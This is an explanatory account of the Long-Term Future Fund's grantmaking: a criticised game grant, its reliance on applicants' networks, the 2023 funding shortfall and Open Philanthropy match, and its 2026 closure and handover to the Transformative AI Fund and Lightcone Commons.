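In July 2022 the fund approved $100,000 for Lone Pine Games to develop and market a video game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI that will let people switch it off. Two years later a forum user complained that no game had appeared and that Robert Miles had already explained the problem in free videos in 2017. The user also said that many other grants looked even worse, including some to digital creators who had produced almost nothing.

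Habryka, the main evaluator, agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect and said he probably wouldn't make it again. He still thought games were a promising way to explain AI safety. He said that most early software projects fail and that $100,000 would buy only two to five months of a good engineer's time at market rates. The fund had also approved the grant when money from FTX and others was plentiful and good projects were hard to find. He wrote that donors who wanted GiveWell's level of rigour should not give to the LTFF, because nobody could offer that for work on the long-term future.

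Parikh said he was not excited about grants of this kind because progress reports on speculative advocacy had rarely shown good results. He would have liked more public evaluation of past grants. The fund had commissioned some, but he was unhappy with the results.

Readers also asked what the fund had done to protect its money. Grantees had to report every six months, but the fund had not tied this grantee's instalments to results. It believed the developer had worked the promised hours, and it was reluctant to demand money back for poor progress when the two sides had never agreed what good progress would be.

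In what seems to be the strongest criticism, another reader argued that a funder that accepts a high risk of failure should expect most games or videos to attract little attention, but that people paid to make something should nearly always make it. Habryka's comparison with start-ups partly answers this, since plenty of software companies also fail before they release anything, but it doesn't explain why the fund paid without agreeing any milestones. The fund said it would probably set milestones if it made a similar grant again, though doing so could double the time an evaluation took.

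One failed game is not enough to tell how common such failures were, and the user who raised it did not publish a full list of the others. Someone suggested spending 2% of the budget on an independent evaluator to find out. Two percent of the LTFF's total grants would have been about $700,000, which would pay two people for much longer than a week.

### Familiar applicants and unfamiliar subjects

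In a comment on *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, a former manager criticised the fund's reliance on personal networks. The former manager had left because of work on the board of Effective Ventures after FTX collapsed, but stayed away because of those networks and the lack of supervision. The fund's managers had also relied on the opinion of Open Philanthropy, a larger funder, about applicants, so someone it had overlooked might do no better at the LTFF.

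Habryka had described a similar pattern in 2019. He said the managers had turned down some good plans because they had no quick way to assess the people behind them, and that this probably explained why so many grantees were people they had dealt with before. He had never interacted directly with about six of the 14 grantees he wrote about, but somebody on the committee usually knew someone who knew the applicant. Applicants could also earn trust through their public writing. Checking a complete stranger took another five to ten hours, and he thought skipping those checks would make the average grant harmful.

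Some of the connections were close. Alex Zhu recommended $30,000 for Anand Srinivasan and disclosed in his write-up that they had founded a software company together. He gave nearly the same reason for this grant as for two other $30,000 grants: he found the research promising and learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked to the researcher. Zhu had real evidence of Srinivasan's ability from seeing his work up close, but a stranger with an equally good idea had no way to provide such evidence.

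One reader replied that two people working full-time for a month was a reasonable amount of work for distributing nearly $1 million. Habryka agreed that the field needed more people who could assess grants, but said that most other funders in the field had even fewer staff for the money they gave away. That would not have helped an applicant whom none of the funders knew.

Habryka had told the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a research group that had applied without success, that he was not very excited about reaching out to policymakers and was unsure how to judge such work. In the 2019 discussion, the institute replied that someone who knew the subject should have reviewed its application, and suggested using outside experts, as scientific funders do. Habryka pointed out that he had one of five votes and had been mildly in favour of the grant. He accepted that the field was short of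 people who could assess work across several disciplines, and hoped that public discussion of his write-ups would help him learn about subjects he knew less well.

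## The 2023 funding shortfall and the 2026 closure

Until August 2023 most of the LTFF's money had come from donors other than Open Philanthropy, but the fund's spending grew faster than small donors could cover. It spent $1.4 million in 2020 and expected to spend $3 million to $8 million in 2021. To help cover the increase, EA Funds applied for $1 million to $1.5 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn and a few other donors to make. Later that year Bergal and colleagues reported that Tallinn had given $675,000.

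Open Philanthropy provided 40% of the LTFF's funding in 2022, according to *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, an appeal by Zhang and Parikh. Open Philanthropy also provided 84% of the funding for the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), a sister fund that supports the effective altruism movement. The LTFF received $7.4 million that year, about $3 million of it from Open Philanthropy. Zhang and Parikh put the LTFF's payments for 2022 at $12 million. That may be too high, since Bergal counted about $9.1 million in the year to March 2023, but either figure means the fund was spending its savings. By early July 2023 it had $992,870 left, about one month's spending.

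EA Funds spent about $700,000 a year on operations, equal to 2% of the $35 million its four funds paid out. Between 60 and 80% of the $700,000 went to the host charity for payments, legal work and technology. The rest covered Parikh's salary of about $100,000, contractors, and $60 an hour for grantmakers who did not volunteer. Open Philanthropy had been paying the whole operations budget, so every dollar from the public could go to grantees. The low spending also led to slow replies and patchy records.

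### Separating from Open Philanthropy

The two organisations shared people as well as money. Bergal joined Open Philanthropy two months after she became chair of the LTFF, and Max Daniel, who chaired the EAIF, joined in 2022. Claire Zabel supervised both of them there. She also sat on the board of Effective Ventures in the UK and regularly met Parikh to advise him on EA Funds' strategy and daily problems.

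In EA Funds' August 2023 update, Parikh wrote that he and Open Philanthropy had become keener on an independent funder after the FTX Future Fund shut down. That fund had given away money from FTX's founders, and its closure left many small projects relying on Open Philanthropy. If the LTFF were clearly separate, applicants could disagree with Open Philanthropy with less worry about their next grant. Each organisation would also be less exposed to the other's mistakes. Open Philanthropy's staff had proposed the first steps towards separation earlier that year.

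Parikh had seen signs that closeness to Open Philanthropy was affecting grant decisions. Several fund managers had told him they should give more weight to Open Philanthropy's views when choosing grants. Parikh and the Open Philanthropy employee who evaluated EA Funds both disagreed.

Bergal and Daniel agreed to step down as chairs, and Parikh would meet a different board member. Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grant with a six-month match of $2 for every $1 that others donated, up to $3.5 million for each of the two funds. It would not match very large donors, such as anyone giving more than $20 million a year to the wider field, because Zabel thought matching them could leave the funds dependent on another major donor.

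Zabel said that Open Philanthropy wanted to guard against its own blind spots while saving its money for the projects it thought best. The match would give more weight to the judgement of outsiders who had looked at the LTFF and liked it. She asked people not to read the match as a strong endorsement, though she said the funds seemed to have reasonable processes and had often supported valuable projects that Open Philanthropy had not come across.

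She also said that the matching money would otherwise probably go to Open Philanthropy's other longtermist grants. A donor who gave $1 would therefore send $3 to the LTFF but take $2 away from those grants. Zhang calculated that if Open Philanthropy's other grants did 90% as much good per dollar as the LTFF's, the donor's $1 would achieve as much as $1.20 given without a match. If they did 10% as much good, it would achieve as much as $2.80.

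One commenter suspected that the match was an exit grant, a generous last payment to an organisation that a funder has decided to stop supporting. Open Philanthropy had done something similar when it spun off its work on criminal justice reform. *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* reports that Open Philanthropy stopped making most new longtermist commitments after FTX collapsed. It had just raised its bar for these grants, and the commenter noted that about half of its earlier ones would have missed the new bar. The commenter thought the LTFF might miss it too, or that Open Philanthropy might prefer to choose grants itself now that Bergal and Daniel would have more time for it.

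The commenter was replying to Parikh, who had said that Open Philanthropy's past grants and its matching offer were some evidence that it thought the money would do more good at the two funds than elsewhere. But a funder planning to withdraw might also offer a match, and Zabel did not commit to anything beyond the six months. The commenter's suspicion is compatible with the reasons Zabel gave, because Open Philanthropy could sincerely want an independent LTFF and still think its own grants were better value.

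### How much the fund needed

In his update, Parikh asked donors for $1.27 million more than they were already likely to give. He wanted to make $1 million of grants a month and expected $120,000 a month in donations, which the match would turn into $360,000. That left a shortfall of $640,000 a month. Because the match would add two dollars to each new dollar donated, he asked donors for a third of the shortfall, about $213,000 a month for six months.

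This left out the $3.5 million cap on Open Philanthropy's match. If donors had given exactly what Parikh asked for, on top of the $720,000 he already expected, their donations would have totaled $1.99 million. A full match would have been $3.98 million, so the cap would have left the LTFF almost $500,000 short.

Zhang and Parikh corrected the request in their appeal at the end of August, and added $200,000 for the LTFF's share of running costs.

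| Six months from August 2023 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Grants at $1 million a month | $6.0 million |
| Running costs | $0.2 million |
| **Total needed** | **$6.2 million** |
| Donations already expected | $0.7 million |
| Match on those donations | $1.4 million |
| **Gap** | **$4.1 million** |
| Further donations that would earn a match | $1.05 million |
| Match on them, up to the cap | $2.1 million |
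| Further donations beyond the cap | $0.95 million |

The new request was therefore about $2 million, roughly $700,000 more than the previous one. About $500,000 of the increase came from accounting for the cap, and the rest came from the running costs.

The largest figure in the calculation, $1 million a month, was based on a judgement about which grants were worth making. Bergal had set that funding bar after FTX collapsed, and a higher bar would have produced a smaller gap. Habryka thought the next $1.3 million, including the match, would pay for some of the best grants he had seen as a grantmaker. He was unsure about the value of anything beyond about $2 million, and he had not raised money for the fund publicly because of his reservations about it.

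### Grants on hold

While the managers waited for money, they put about the bottom 40% of grants above their bar on hold, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's report on grants up to April 2023. Some applicants did not know about the delay. One had applied in late April and emailed twice over four months without an answer. The fund apologised after the applicant complained on the forum.

Parikh guessed that $100 in August would be as useful to the fund as $140 three months later, or $350 six months later, after the match had ended. Tyler Maule, a forum user, found this implausible and asked whether any grantee would prefer $10,000 at once to $14,000 in three months. Eth replied that extra money would mostly fund more people, and that promising grantees larger payments later would cause many problems, which he did not list. Maule pointed out that many of the borderline grants were stipends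 lasting six to 12 months, and suggested paying half at once and the rest when the large donors arrived.

Maule also suggested borrowing against the $3 million to $6 million, including matching funds, that Zhang expected by the end of the year. Zhang was open to this but noted that if an urgent public appeal brought in neither donations nor promises, the fund would have much less reason to expect the money in December. Splitting the stipends carried a similar risk, because grantees might give up other jobs and then not receive the second half.

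At least one potential large donor did not give for a different reason. A LessWrong user said they would have sent $300,000 to $400,000 that day if they had not feared that AI safety money was helping to make AI more powerful. With the match, the fund could have received $900,000 to $1.2 million.

By 13 September the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million, including firm promises, which came to $3.3 million with the match. Zhang calculated that this would cover spending of about $550,000 a month and said the fund was no longer very short of money for the next six months, though it could still use more. By 21 December donors had used up the match, so they must have given at least $1.75 million, for a total of at least $5.25 million with Open Philanthropy's contribution. The EAIF had drawn only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million match by then.

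The LTFF had therefore found more support than its sister fund. But two-thirds of the $5.25 million came from Open Philanthropy, compared with 40% of the LTFF's funding in 2022, so in the short run the match made the fund more dependent on Open Philanthropy. The match also did not restore the old pace of spending. The LTFF paid $5.36 million in grants in the 11 months to March 2024, or just under $500,000 a month, half of what the managers had wanted.

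Spending seems to have fallen again after that. The fund's published rounds total roughly $26 million through March 2024, and EA Funds reported a total of just under $35 million when the LTFF closed. That leaves about $9 million for the last 28 months, or a little over $300,000 a month. The true figure would be higher if EA Funds left some private grants out of its total. The LTFF still had about $3.7 million in August 2026, enough for about a year at that rate, so running out of money was not the reason it closed.

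### Why the fund closed

In the Long-Term Future Fund's closing announcement, Parikh gave his own reasons for closing the fund and warned that the other managers might not share all of them. Few funders supported AI safety when the LTFF opened in 2017. By 2026 several had large programmes for technical research, policy, training and career changes, and others wanted help giving away billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. Parikh thought the field most needed to get better at noticing important, overlooked ideas and acting on them quickly. He did not think a shortage of people to read applications was the main obstacle to spending so much money well.

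The managers also had other work that seemed more valuable to them. Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform for distributing grants.

Parikh's third reason was friction with CEA over the unusual grants he liked best, which could put CEA's reputation and legal position at risk. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable but said that he personally preferred not to keep working within those limits. He also said that EA Funds and CEA were trying to make such grants easier for the new team.

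The growth in other funders better explains why the managers felt free to leave than why the work could stop. On the same day, 11 August 2026, EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF) to do much of the same work, arguing that many institutions still did not make very small grants. The managers' other opportunities and the friction with CEA therefore seem the more important reasons.

Parikh decided not to give the LTFF's name to the new team because he thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. Under the old name, the new managers would have started with a reputation, good or bad, that they had not earned. TAIF's scope was also narrower, since it would fund work on biosecurity and nuclear weapons only where that work overlapped with AI.

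### The last $3.7 million

The managers thought donors had trusted them personally to spend the money, so they kept control of about three-quarters of it. They set aside roughly $2.8 million for people who had already applied to the LTFF and for other longtermist projects, and gave TAIF the remaining $0.9 million or so to start with. Splitting the money this way meant they did not have to lower their standards for grants just to spend it all.

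Most of the $2.8 million went into the first round of Lightcone Commons, and the fund would distribute the rest through its usual process. In the platform's launch announcement, Habryka listed about $2 million from the LTFF and expected the round to give away $15 million to $25 million. The managers copied almost all current LTFF applications to the platform if the applicants had agreed to let other funders see them.

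Lightcone Commons uses a version of the S-Process, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) had used to make recommendations to Tallinn and others. Each evaluator says which project should get the first dollar, and how much it should receive before another project becomes a better use of the next dollar. Funders decide in the same way which evaluators' advice to follow and how far, or they can choose projects directly. The software then calculates where everyone's money would go.

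When two funders want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose the LTFF has $2 million and wants to give a project up to $150,000, while another funder has $10 million and wants to give up to $100,000. They share the first $100,000, with the LTFF paying about $16,700 and the larger funder about $83,300. The LTFF then pays the last $50,000 alone.

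The LTFF averaged its managers' scores, so unimpressed managers could get an application rejected. On the platform, by contrast, nobody can block a grant that another funder wants to make, so a project needs only one enthusiastic evaluator whom some funder trusts.

Habryka both managed the LTFF and ran the organisation that owned the platform. He and Parikh were also evaluators on the platform. The platform normally charges 3% and its evaluators another 2%, which would have come to about $100,000 on the LTFF's contribution. Lightcone waived both fees.

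A commenter welcomed the waiver but said bias in who got the money was the more important danger. In such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The commenter thought this was inevitable and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it. Even with the waiver, the platform stood to benefit from the LTFF's money, because a larger first round could help it attract other funders. Tallinn had promised $10 million only if others contributed $10 million, and the LTFF's money would presumably count towards that. However, the other pledges Habryka listed came to about $12 million, enough to meet the condition without the LTFF.

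One of those pledges, about $5 million, came from Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, who had given away more than $1 billion through it. The LTFF had spent 2023 trying to become less dependent on Open Philanthropy, and was now spending its last money alongside Moskovitz. Each funder on the platform controlled its own budget, so his pledge gave him no say over the LTFF's share.

Habryka planned to announce the first recommendations by 23 October 2026. By mid-November Lightcone Commons had decided the round's grants and published a report about them on its website.

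### A full-time successor

Lowe Lundin, who had led AI grantmaking at the foundation Astralis, became TAIF's full-time head. EA Funds was also hiring a full-time colleague to work mainly on grants, and someone to run operations across all its funds. It hoped to copy its Animal Welfare Fund, which had raised much more money after Karolina Sarek took charge full-time and hired a team. Full-time staffing went against Parikh's view that the best grantmakers spend most of their time doing other work, but Parikh agreed to advise the new fund.

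EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* gives the usual grant size as $10,000 to $150,000, so TAIF would make much the same kind of small, early grants as the LTFF. Lundin argued that a lot of money from the AI industry was about to reach charities and that too few organisations existed to spend it. A first grant of $25,000 could decide whether someone tried to start an organisation. Like the LTFF, TAIF expected most of its grants to achieve little.

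Lundin made more specific promises about reporting than the LTFF had kept in its later years. TAIF would publish a report every quarter, with the first due before the end of 2026, and explain a representative selection of its grants. It would leave private grants out of its public database but include them in the totals. He was more cautious about speed and declined to name a deadline for decisions until his team could meet it. He asked people to judge TAIF by its reports rather than by its launch announcement.

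Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) explains that the organisation would not extend its recommendation of the LTFF to TAIF, because the team was new and the scope had changed. EA Funds agreed to a new evaluation in early 2027, when TAIF should have enough grants to assess. Until then, Giving What We Can would let people donate to TAIF through its website but would not recommend the fund.

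The decision also affected donors who had left the choice of fund to Giving What We Can. Its fund for catastrophic risks had relied on only the LTFF and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, which Longview was also closing. Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements in 2026, but only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was available and ready for an evaluation. Donations that arrived before October 2026 would still go to the two closing funds for their final grants. Giving What We Can expected to hold at least part of later donations until it finished its 2027 evaluations.
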